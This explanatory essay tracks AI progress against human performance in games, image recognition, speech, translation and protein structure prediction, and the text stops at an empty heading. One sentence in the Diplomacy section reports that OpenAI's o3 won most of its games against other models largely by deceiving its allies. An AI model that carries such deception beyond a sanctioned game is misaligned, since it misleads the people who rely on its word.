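DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but others rebuilt it from the published papers. Facebook released ELF OpenGo, and volunteers produced Leela Zero and KataGo, so anyone with a good computer can now study with a superhuman program. Researchers have found that an unusual strategy can beat a program that is superhuman against ordinary opponents.

Whether human players have improved is disputed. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Each move's score was 100 minus the percentage points of winning probability it lost compared with KataGo's choice. Scores were nearly flat for 66 years and rose after 2016. They rose by about 0.6 points for moves that repeated known sequences and about 1.1 points for moves that led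 to unprecedented positions.

The team tested whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. The gain remained when the team left out the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how people memorise Go, because players learn local corner patterns rather than whole boards. In one of the blogger's own games, the full position was new from move 7, yet both sides were still playing memorised patterns at move 36. The study covers only the first 60 moves of games that run to about 240, and earlier work by Shin's group found no improvement after move 60.

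This objection seriously weakens the case against memorisation, but not the finding that openings improved. The earlier work also found gains among players with access to AI programs and none among those without, so the programs probably caused the change. The evidence on later play is weaker than it looks, because once one side is far ahead, even a bad move barely changes the winning probability. A real improvement in the second half of the game might therefore not show up in the scores.

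## Poker, StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

Chess and Go players take turns and see the whole board. Poker players hold cards that their opponents cannot see. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, fog hides most of the map and both sides act at once in real time. Dota 2 is also played in teams of five. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously.

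Hidden information changes what counts as a good move. Suppose a poker pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100 on the last round. The opponent risks 100 to win 200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. A player who never bluffs will get no calls with a strong hand, while one who bluffs half the time loses money to anyone who always calls. The value of betting a strong hand therefore depends on how often the same player would have bet a weak one. A chess program can score a position without considering how the player would have acted in a different one. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, attribute the difficulty of building AI for games with hidden information to this dependence.

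### Poker

Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues introduced the method behind most strong poker programs, counterfactual regret minimisation, in 2007. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with a random strategy and plays both sides of the game.
2. At each decision, it calculates what every available action would have earned if the rest of its strategy had stayed the same. An action's regret is that amount minus what the strategy actually earned. The program weights it by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead to that decision.
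3. It adds the regret to a running total for that action.
4. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring negative ones.
5. After many rounds, it averages all the strategies it has used.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows rock against paper loses one point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a point, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The player next chooses scissors with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third. If both players learn this way, their average probabilities approach one third for each shape. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages approach an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run.

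Programs first mastered two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Polaris, from the University of Alberta, narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 and won a second match against other professionals in 2008. In January 2015 the Alberta group announced Cepheus, which had trained for 68 days on 4,800 processor cores using a version of regret minimisation. A perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from it on average. A person who played it 12 hours a day for 70 years could not reliably tell it from a perfect player.

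No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size up to a player's whole stack. This gives the two-player game about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ when bet sizes are fixed, so programs have to solve a simplified version and translate the solution back to the full game. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand in the two-player game loses an average of 750.

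| Match | Program | Opponents | Hands | Result per hand | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2015 | Claudico | 4 professionals, one at a time | 80,000 | −92 | Short of the 95% level |
| Late 2016 | DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | +492 | More than 4 standard deviations |
| January 2017 | Libratus | 4 professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | +147 | p = 0.0002 |
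| 2019 | Pluribus | 5 professionals at the table, 13 in all | 10,000 | +48 | p = 0.028 |

Claudico's makers at Carnegie Mellon University called its loss over 80,000 hands a statistical tie, but the most likely explanation is that the professionals were better. Their next program, Libratus, beat all four professionals it played. It computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then worked out a more detailed one for the later part of each hand during play. Overnight, it worked on its responses to the bet sizes that its opponents had used most to probe it. To remove much of the luck, the organisers dealt mirrored cards, so that one professional held the same hand against Libratus that Libratus held against another.

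DeepStack won by a larger margin than Libratus, but against weaker opponents, few of whom specialised in the two-player game. Libratus faced specialists on equal terms. Poker has no official rating list to identify the best human, but the Libratus match is good evidence of superhuman play.

Pluribus extended the result to six players. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, so only play against people could show whether the approach worked. The evidence is weaker than for Libratus, because the win rate of 48 has a standard error of 25 even after a statistical correction for luck. Pluribus computed its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $150 to rent.

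Libratus won 20 months after Claudico lost, but that period covers only the progress from just below the top professionals to above them. The Alberta group had poker programs playing online in the late 1990s, so about 20 years passed between the first serious programs and superhuman play. Nobody seems to have recorded when a program first beat a beginner.

### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat the professional Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin in a one-on-one version limited to a single hero. Visitors to the same event soon beat the program with odd tactics, such as leading its supporting troops away.

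OpenAI Five, the five-player Dota 2 system, started from random play on 30 June 2018. Less than two months later it lost to professional teams at the game's main tournament, even though, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* notes, OpenAI had simplified the game. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Measured from random play to that match, it took nine and a half months to cross the human range.

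*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how the system learned by playing against itself. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero. They played the current version of themselves in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. Wins were too rare to learn from alone, so OpenAI also rewarded events such as collecting resources. The run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or roughly 7 × 10²² operations, over 180 days of actual training.

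Whenever the game or the code changed, OpenAI altered the existing network instead of starting again. It did this over 20 times, and switched the system to a newer version of the game only eight days before the OG match. OpenAI later trained a second system from scratch with the final design. That system took two months and a fifth of the computing, and won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. A large part of the original computing therefore went into finding out how to train the system.

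The match used a restricted version of the game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but the match allowed 17, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules handled some tasks, such as the order in which to buy items. The network also received data about everything visible to its team at every step, while a person must click around the map to see it. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues put typical human visual reaction time at about 250 milliseconds, but found no reliable figures for Dota professionals.

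Two games are also a small sample, so OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, counting 3,140 abandoned games as wins, and 99.0% of the other 4,117. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, so at least one team beat it more than once. OpenAI Five was better than the best team at a restricted version of Dota 2, but nobody showed the same for the version that professionals play.

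### StarCraft II

StarCraft II players run an economy and an army in real time, and a professional can issue several hundred commands a minute. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Wünsch was not playing his usual race (one of the game's three factions), but Komincz was among the ten strongest players of the race he played. All the games used the same map and the same pairing of races.

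Critics complained that AlphaStar saw every visible part of the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera, and that it seemed to control its troops faster than any person could. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) responded that the program averaged about 280 actions a minute to Komincz's 390, took 350 milliseconds to react, and won through better decisions.

Average action rates were a poor measure of speed. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found from replays that Komincz reached his peak rate early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them orders, whereas AlphaStar's peaks came in battles. In 15 games between professionals, combat peaks measured over five seconds were mostly 200 to 350 actions a minute, and Korzekwa could not confirm any above about 450. AlphaStar exceeded 500 in six battles, with perfect accuracy.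 These counts depend on which bursts Korzekwa judged to be combat, but the gap is wide enough to support the conclusion that speed substantially affected the result.

On 24 January 2019, Komincz beat a new version of AlphaStar in a live-streamed game. This version had to move a camera, but it had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the earlier ones, so its loss does not show how much the wide view had helped them.

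According to DeepMind (2019), the next version played under tighter conditions, with a camera view and stricter limits on its actions that Wünsch helped to set. It also played all three races. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports on its anonymous games against people on the official online ladder. Imitating human games alone had put it above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of further training, it was above 99.8% and in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races.

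Self-play alone had not been enough, because a program can cycle through the same strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. DeepMind instead trained a league of agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

The ladder result does not show that AlphaStar could beat the best StarCraft II players under fair conditions. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts it in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, so more than a hundred people could have been at or above its level. Its ratings also rest on 30 final games per race against opponents who did not know whom they were facing, so nobody could practise against it. DeepMind published no match in which the version with the camera and the stricter limits beat the best players.

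Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, though the dates given, 1998 and 2018, are 20 years apart. The period starts with the release of the first StarCraft, when it was probably already possible to write a program that could beat a novice, a judgment based on private conversations with programmers. It ends with the win over Komincz, who finished about 13th in that year's professional standings, so it doesn't extend to the level of the best human. It also covers two different games, because that win was in StarCraft II.

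### Diplomacy

Diplomacy players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate privately, then write their orders in secret. Players need allies, but promises are not binding, so they have to judge when an ally will lie.

Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league between August and October 2022. It predicted what each player was likely to do from the board and the conversation so far, then chose a plan. A language model trained on messages from human games wrote to the other players in line with that plan, and filters removed messages that made no sense or gave too much away. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points in a game, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. The average share in a seven-player game is 14.3%. Cicero finished in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 with at least five.

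The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn and mixed novices with experts. Cicero's score shows that it was much better than the average player of quick online games, but it is weak evidence of how Cicero would do against champions with time to talk. The score also combines negotiation with tactics. In a 2024 study led from the University of Maryland, Cicero played about two dozen more games with people. It usually won through its tactics, but it was poor at persuasion and deception.

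Later work replaced much of this machinery with general language models. In 2024 researchers built an agent called Richelieu around one and reported that it beat Cicero in simulated games. In 2025 developers had unmodified models from several companies play one another, and OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving its allies. Both tests were between machines, so they don't show where the models fall in the human skill range.

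There is no dated record of AI reaching beginner level at Diplomacy. In 2019, programs that learned from data overtook older rule-based ones in a version of the game where players cannot talk to each other. Cicero reached the top tenth of its league in 2022, but no machine had yet beaten the best human player in the full game.

### Stratego and the falling price of a crossing

Two teams tackled Stratego three years apart, so the game shows whether hidden-information games now take fewer resources to master. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns an enemy piece's rank only when it fights. A hold'em player can hold 1,326 different hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in over 10³³ ways. Poker's search methods need more computation as the hidden information grows, which rules them out for Stratego.

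Stratego programs barely played at amateur level when DeepMind presented DeepNash in 2022. DeepNash learned by self-play and chose its moves without looking ahead. It ranked third on the online platform Gravon, still below the best human players. Sokota and colleagues' Ataraxos added a second network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from how those pieces have moved. Before each move, it samples plausible arrangements, plays out the candidate moves in each, and adjusts its choice based on the results.

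In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent the most weeks at number one. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The conditions if anything favoured Niemeijer, who had three weeks to play, a payment for each win or draw, and an opponent that did not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to that year's world championship. AI went from amateur level to surpassing the best human in about three years.

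Training Ataraxos's main networks took 16 graphics processors one week, cost a few thousand dollars in total, and used about one five-hundredth of the computing that DeepNash did. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, gives the Ataraxos team's estimate of DeepNash's cost as $3 million to $4.5 million. Part of the saving came from a simulator that runs millions of moves a second on graphics processors. Ataraxos also learned more from each game, needing only a thirtieth as many as DeepNash. It made large changes to its strategy early in training and smaller ones later, which kept self-play from cycling through the same strategies.

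Pluribus was already trained cheaply, and cheap training now works in games with far more hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online war game with fog of war and half-second turns. Random play almost never wins, so they started training with the two bases a few squares apart and moved them further apart as the program improved. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. Unlike AlphaStar, it needed no human games or league of opponents. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II and has only several thousand active players, so the top of its human range is probably lower.

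## Image recognition, speech recognition and translation: disputed claims of human parity

Games have rules that determine who won, but when the task is to name the object in a photograph, transcribe a phone call or translate a news article, people have to decide which answers are correct and whose performance serves as the human baseline. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers announced that machines had matched or beaten people at all three tasks. Other researchers then changed the baseline, the scoring or the test material, and the machines often fell behind again.

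### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of these categories, which include cowboy boots and nearly 120 breeds of dog. Programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then labelled 100,000 others, whose correct labels the organisers kept secret.

Each photograph has a single official label, even if it shows several things. A program therefore gets five guesses per photograph, and the organisers count the answer as correct if any guess matches the label. If the label is "desk", a program that guesses monitor, keyboard, mouse, lamp and desk is correct. Top-5 error is the share of photographs on which all five guesses are wrong.

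| Date | Best result | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | Microsoft, outside the contest | 4.94% |
| December 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% |

The results up to 2014 come from the organisers' own paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). They call 2012 the turning point. That year's winner, AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, which slides small pattern detectors across the picture and passes the results to further layers of detectors. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and was trained on graphics processors. The runner-up used older methods and had an error rate of 26.2%, no better than the previous year's winner.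 A year later, the vast majority of entrants used convolutional networks.

Adding more layers stopped helping around 2014. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft compared networks of 18 and 34 layers. The deeper one did worse, even on the photographs it had trained on. They then added shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output, so that the block only has to learn a correction. With shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network on a single guess fell from 28.5% to 25.0%, and the 18-layer network no longer beat it. Shortcuts also made networks of 152 layers trainable, and a combination of six networks with shortcuts, of different depths, won the 2015 contest.

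### One labeller's error rate

The human error rate that these systems beat comes almost entirely from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He describes the test in the blog post *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. His interface showed each photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. After practising on 500 photographs, he labelled 1,500 from the test set and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong.

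A second labeller, who had practised on only 100 photographs, mislabelled 12.0% of a set of 258, while GoogLeNet mislabelled 5.8% of the same 258. Nearly half of the second labeller's errors came from not thinking of the right category. In 2014, GoogLeNet was therefore worse than one trained person, Karpathy, and far better than another.

Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. Of Karpathy's 76 errors, 28 were confusions between similar categories, such as related kinds of animal, and 18 came from overlooking a category. Without those 18, which further practice might have removed, his error rate would have been 3.9%. GoogLeNet identified most dog breeds correctly but had trouble with small or thin objects and colour-filtered photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues also looked at the 204 photographs that both people had labelled. They counted a photograph as correct if either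 person got it right, which gave a human error rate of 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9%.

In February 2015, Microsoft's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below Karpathy's 5.1%. The margin means little because Karpathy's figure rests on 1,500 photographs, which gives it a 95% interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%. The 3.57% result ten months later is clearly below that interval. The February paper warned that its result did not show that machines see better than people in general, because machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

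### Three years, or between one and four

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that machines took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Five people connected with the project set the untrained level by trying the task with Karpathy's interface. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%, and AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that median.

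Five volunteers are a weak basis for dating when AI entered the human range. The 2011 winner, with an error rate of 25.8%, beat the worst of them, but no contest entry beat the best until 2014. Depending on which of the five represents an untrained person, AI took between one and four years to cross the range.

The end date is better supported, although the error rate given for it is not directly comparable with Karpathy's. AI Impacts gives the Microsoft network's error in 2015 as 4.5%. The figure in the Microsoft paper is 4.49%, for a single network on the 50,000 validation photographs, which developers use to compare their own designs. Karpathy labelled photographs from the secret test set, so his result should be compared with the contest entry's 3.57% or the 4.94% from February. Both are from 2015, so the date does not change. The human range may extend further, though, since nobody knows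 what a highly talented person would score after years of practice.

AI Impacts also timed the detection of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. Automated systems started just below expert level and took around ten years to reach it. AI crossed the human range on ImageNet in less than a third of that time, though that range was much wider. In 2016 a Google network graded photographs for retinopathy about as well as a group of ophthalmologists, but the group's majority vote determined the correct answers, so the test could not have shown that the network was better than the group's consensus.

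### New photographs

A network that has learned to recognise objects should do as well on new photographs of the same kind. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a new set of 10,000 photographs, repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. The photographs came from the same website and period, and paid online workers checked them. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original set to 90% on the new one, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

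Recht and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy was not caused by years of tuning networks to the old test photographs. The networks kept nearly the same ranking on the new set, and each point of accuracy gained on the old photographs corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If tuning had been the cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. The new photographs were probably a little harder, since picking only the easiest candidates brought scores back almost exactly to their old level.

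Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how the new set was matched to the old one. The match relied on the share of workers who agreed that a photograph fitted its label. That share is a noisy measure when few workers judge each photograph, so some photographs seem to fit their labels better than they do. After correction for this, only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points of accuracy lost on a single guess remained unexplained.

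The extra difficulty of the new set explains the networks' drop in accuracy but doesn't support the claim of parity, because it hardly affects people's scores. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had five trained people label photographs from both sets. None scored more than 0.9 points lower on the new set, and one did slightly better, while every network lost between 5 and 8 points.

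### Better labels

Shankar and colleagues also changed the scoring. Top-5 scoring can be too generous. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five and be right without telling them apart. Allowing only one guess is too harsh, because a photograph of a wedding may carry the official label "picket fence". The team had three reviewers check every answer that 72 networks had given on about 40,000 photographs, and accepted all the correct ones. About 18% of the original photographs had more than one right answer. Their measure, multi-label accuracy, is the share of photographs on which a single guess matches any accepted answer.

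The five people, who also wrote the paper, trained far longer than Karpathy had. They practised on 3,000 photographs with immediate feedback, used a 400-page guide to the categories and got help with dog breeds from the American Kennel Club. They scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. Three of them had reviewed the test photographs and then waited six months before taking the test, but the highest scorer had never seen them.

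By this measure, all five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the networks of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Only the newest networks of 2020 were on a par with the best person, scoring 95.5% against the person's 97.3% on a sample of 1,000 photographs. On the 590 object categories, which exclude animals, the best person scored over 99% and the best network 95%.

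Machines outscored people on the original labels partly because they had learned the habits of the people who made those labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, re-examined the labels of the 50,000 validation photographs. They kept the official label wherever a varied set of networks all agreed with it, and had five raters judge each of the other 24,889 photographs. Pictures of desktop computers, for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that chose at random among the correct answers would match the official label on about 30% of these pictures, but the best networks matched it on 71%, because they had picked up cues about which correct answer the official label would be. Each point gained on the official labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among older networks, but only 0.51 among newer ones.

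Better labels also raised the models' scores. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes made by a large Google network. In 298 cases (44%), the network's answer was right or defensible, or the official label was wrong. In one case, the reviewers accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car only after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up its taxis.

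After these corrections the strongest network scored 98.6%, against 97.4% for the best person from Shankar and colleagues' study. The network led on animals and other living things, 98.4% to 95.4%, but trailed on objects, 98.8% to 99.0%, a gap of about one photograph. Over a third of its remaining errors were ones that people familiar with the categories would find obviously wrong, such as mistaking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle, an error made by another network in the study.

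| Test | People compared | When machines caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Five guesses, original labels | Second labeller, 100 practice photographs | 2013 |
| Five guesses, original labels | Karpathy, 500 practice photographs | 2015 |
| One guess, any correct answer | Best of five trained people | About level in 2020, ahead in 2022 |
| The same, objects only | Best of five trained people | About level in 2022 |
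| Heavily distorted pictures, 16 broad categories | Best of 19 students | Level or ahead in 2025 |

The last row comes from *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies had found people much better than machines at recognising distorted pictures. But modern networks train on huge collections of web pictures that already contain blur and noise, so Li and colleagues invented six distortions that hardly ever occur there. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds in a dark room and earned a bonus for good scores. The best networks matched or beat the best students. More viewing time might have helped the students, and the test used sixteen broad categories, which leave out most of what makes ImageNet hard for people.

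Researchers are still correcting ImageNet's labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that about 12% of the official validation labels are wrong, that a third of the photographs have several right answers and that 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 categories. The best specialised network scored 91.4% on the new labels, almost the same as on the old ones. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored five points higher on the new labels, but still only 77.6%. In an earlier case study, the team's trained annotators reconsidered difficult photographs where they had disagreed with a language model, and accepted the model's answer about half the time. Pictures of toys and drawings still lower every system's score by 1 to 10 points, a weakness that Russakovsky and colleagues had noticed in GoogLeNet.

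### Speech: which transcribers?

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate. They line up the machine's transcript with a careful reference transcript and count the wrong words (S), the missing words (D) and the extra words (I). With N words in the reference,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If the reference has 20 words and the machine gets one wrong, drops one and adds one, the rate is 3/20, or 15%. Because extra words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

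The best-known test of speech recognition is Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. In 1997 Richard Lippmann of MIT compared published results and found error rates on such calls of 43% for machines and about 4% for people. Machines improved, but according to a January 2017 overview by the blogger srconstantin, their error rates on conversation levelled off well above 10% before deep neural networks arrived. In 2011 a Microsoft group used such a network to cut the error rate on Switchboard from 27.4% to 18.5%, and by September 2016 Microsoft had reached 6.3%.

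A month later Microsoft announced human parity. Its system had an error rate of 5.9%, the same as the professional transcribers it had hired. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the system scored 11.1% and the transcribers 11.3%. In March 2017 IBM reported a system with a 5.5% error rate but said it had not reached parity. IBM had several professionals transcribe the same calls, added a quality check and used the best result, which gave human error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Microsoft's next system reached 5.1% on Switchboard in August 2017.

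On Switchboard, the choice of transcribers changed the date of parity by only ten months. It mattered much more on CallHome, where machines had matched Microsoft's human baseline in 2016 but were still 3.5 percentage points behind IBM's in 2017, when IBM's system had a word error rate of 10.3%. Lippmann's older estimate of 4% for human error would also have put parity on Switchboard later.

A conversation between two people on a clear telephone line is also an easy case for speech recognition. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The average error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers, many of whom spoke African American English. The same year, the best systems in a contest on recordings of dinner parties, with several people talking at once, got roughly three words in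 ten wrong, even though the organisers supplied information on who was speaking when.

Noise alone is now less of an obstacle to speech recognition. In 2024 Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff had native British English listeners and several systems transcribe speech through noise and face masks. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it did no better. The smaller systems did worse than the listeners.

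### Translation: sentences or documents?

Translation has no single right answer, so error rates are not a suitable measure. Developers long relied on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. BLEU can fail to reflect real progress. In 2016 Google's new neural system got unremarkable scores of 0.40 for translation into French and 0.26 into German, yet srconstantin notes that human judges rated its translations far above those of the older system. Claims of parity therefore depend on human judges and what they are shown.

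In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. The sentences came from the 2017 test of WMT, the yearly machine translation conference and contest. Bilingual crowd workers scored each translated sentence on its own, from 0 to 100, for how well it conveyed the original. Microsoft defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations, and its best systems met that definition.

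Two groups responded to Microsoft's claim of human parity within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators choose between Microsoft's machine translations and human ones. When the translators judged single sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine's version in 50% of cases and the human's in 41%, a difference that chance could explain. When they judged whole articles for accuracy, they preferred the human's version in 52% of cases and the machine's in 37%. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could translate the same name in two ways within an article, which a reader can't see when judging one sentence at a time. For fluency, the translators preferred the human versions of both sentences and articles.

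*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral et al., 2018) reported that half of the test's Chinese sentences were translations of articles first written in English. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the original language, which makes it easier to translate back. The human translations were better than the machine's on sentences first written in Chinese. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than less expert judges did.

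Professional translators and crowd workers continued to disagree for years about whether machines had matched human translators. In the official evaluation of the 2020 WMT contest, crowd workers rated some systems level with the human translators or above them. Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google then had professionals mark every error in entries to the contest, with the surrounding text in view. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations.

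WMT has since changed its methods in the direction the critics wanted. In 2024, professional annotators marked errors in 11 language pairs, and a general-purpose language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the winners in nine of them. The organisers still put "MT Is Not Solved Yet" in the title of their report. For some language pairs, judges have scored the best systems at least as high as the human translations. This comparison also depends on the quality of the human translations, which varies by language because they usually come from agencies on ordinary commissions. In 2025, the organisers chose harder passages and longer texts because the usual ones no longer separated the best systems well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for most of the language pairs that people judged.

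## Protein structure prediction: slow years, then AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long and built from 20 kinds. In a living cell the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the amino acid sequence from a gene, but to measure the shape they have to fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein or image frozen copies of it with an electron microscope. The blogger couteiral recalls that this often took years and millions of dollars for a single protein. For most proteins the sequence fixes the shape, so a program could in principle calculate the shape from the sequence. Researchers tried for half a century to write such a program.

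### A blind contest

By the early 1990s several groups had reported success at predicting protein structures, but some may have already known the answers. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since. The organisers find proteins whose shape a laboratory has just measured but not published, or is about to measure, and release only the sequences. Research teams usually have three weeks to send in their models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the laboratory structures without knowing who sent which. Because the structures are not yet public, contamination is much less of a worry than with most benchmarks.

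The main score is the GDT (global distance test), which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the laboratory structure and measures how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its true position. It counts the percentage of atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averages the four:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and all of them within 8, the GDT is 332/4, or 83. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough guide to the scale. A score near 20 is mostly chance, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too.

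Models cannot in practice reach a perfect score of 100, because laboratory structures contain errors. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, treat about 90 as the point where a model becomes competitive with experiment, because the best models of the easiest proteins had levelled off there in earlier contests. At 90, a typical atom is about 1.5 ångströms out of place, roughly the length of a carbon-carbon bond. Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 contest, set the threshold at 95 in one passage but count a score of 92 as within the experimental range.

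### The hardest proteins, 1994 to 2020

Programs did best when they could copy the known structure of a related protein, called a template, so proteins without one were the real test. The New York Times headlined its report on the second contest "Proteins 1, Computer 0".

| Contest | Best models of the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Little better than chance |
| 2002 to 2012 | Almost no progress |
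| 2016 | GDT around 40 |
| 2018 | Above 60 |
| 2020 | About 85 |

Progress resumed slowly in 2014 and became clear in 2016. DeepMind entered the 2018 contest with a program called AlphaFold and won the category for proteins without templates.

In the blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who also competed that year, projected the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016 forward to 2018. The runner-up, the Zhang group, landed almost exactly on the projection, and AlphaFold made nearly twice the projected gain. AlQuraishi called this "two CASPs in one (really ~1.8x)", which puts AlphaFold about 1.6 years ahead of the trend.

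The estimate rests on only two intervals between contests, and the difficulty of the proteins varies from one contest to the next. AlQuraishi also pointed out that academic groups had made an equally large gain between 2014 and 2016, which drew few headlines. Lupas and colleagues add that AlphaFold produced the best model for only about a third of the proteins. AlphaFold's lead was large by the standards of the contest, but the problem was still open. AlQuraishi thought that if the new trend held, programs might get the overall shape right in two more contests, by 2022, but he saw no particular reason to expect the trend to hold.

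### What changed in the method

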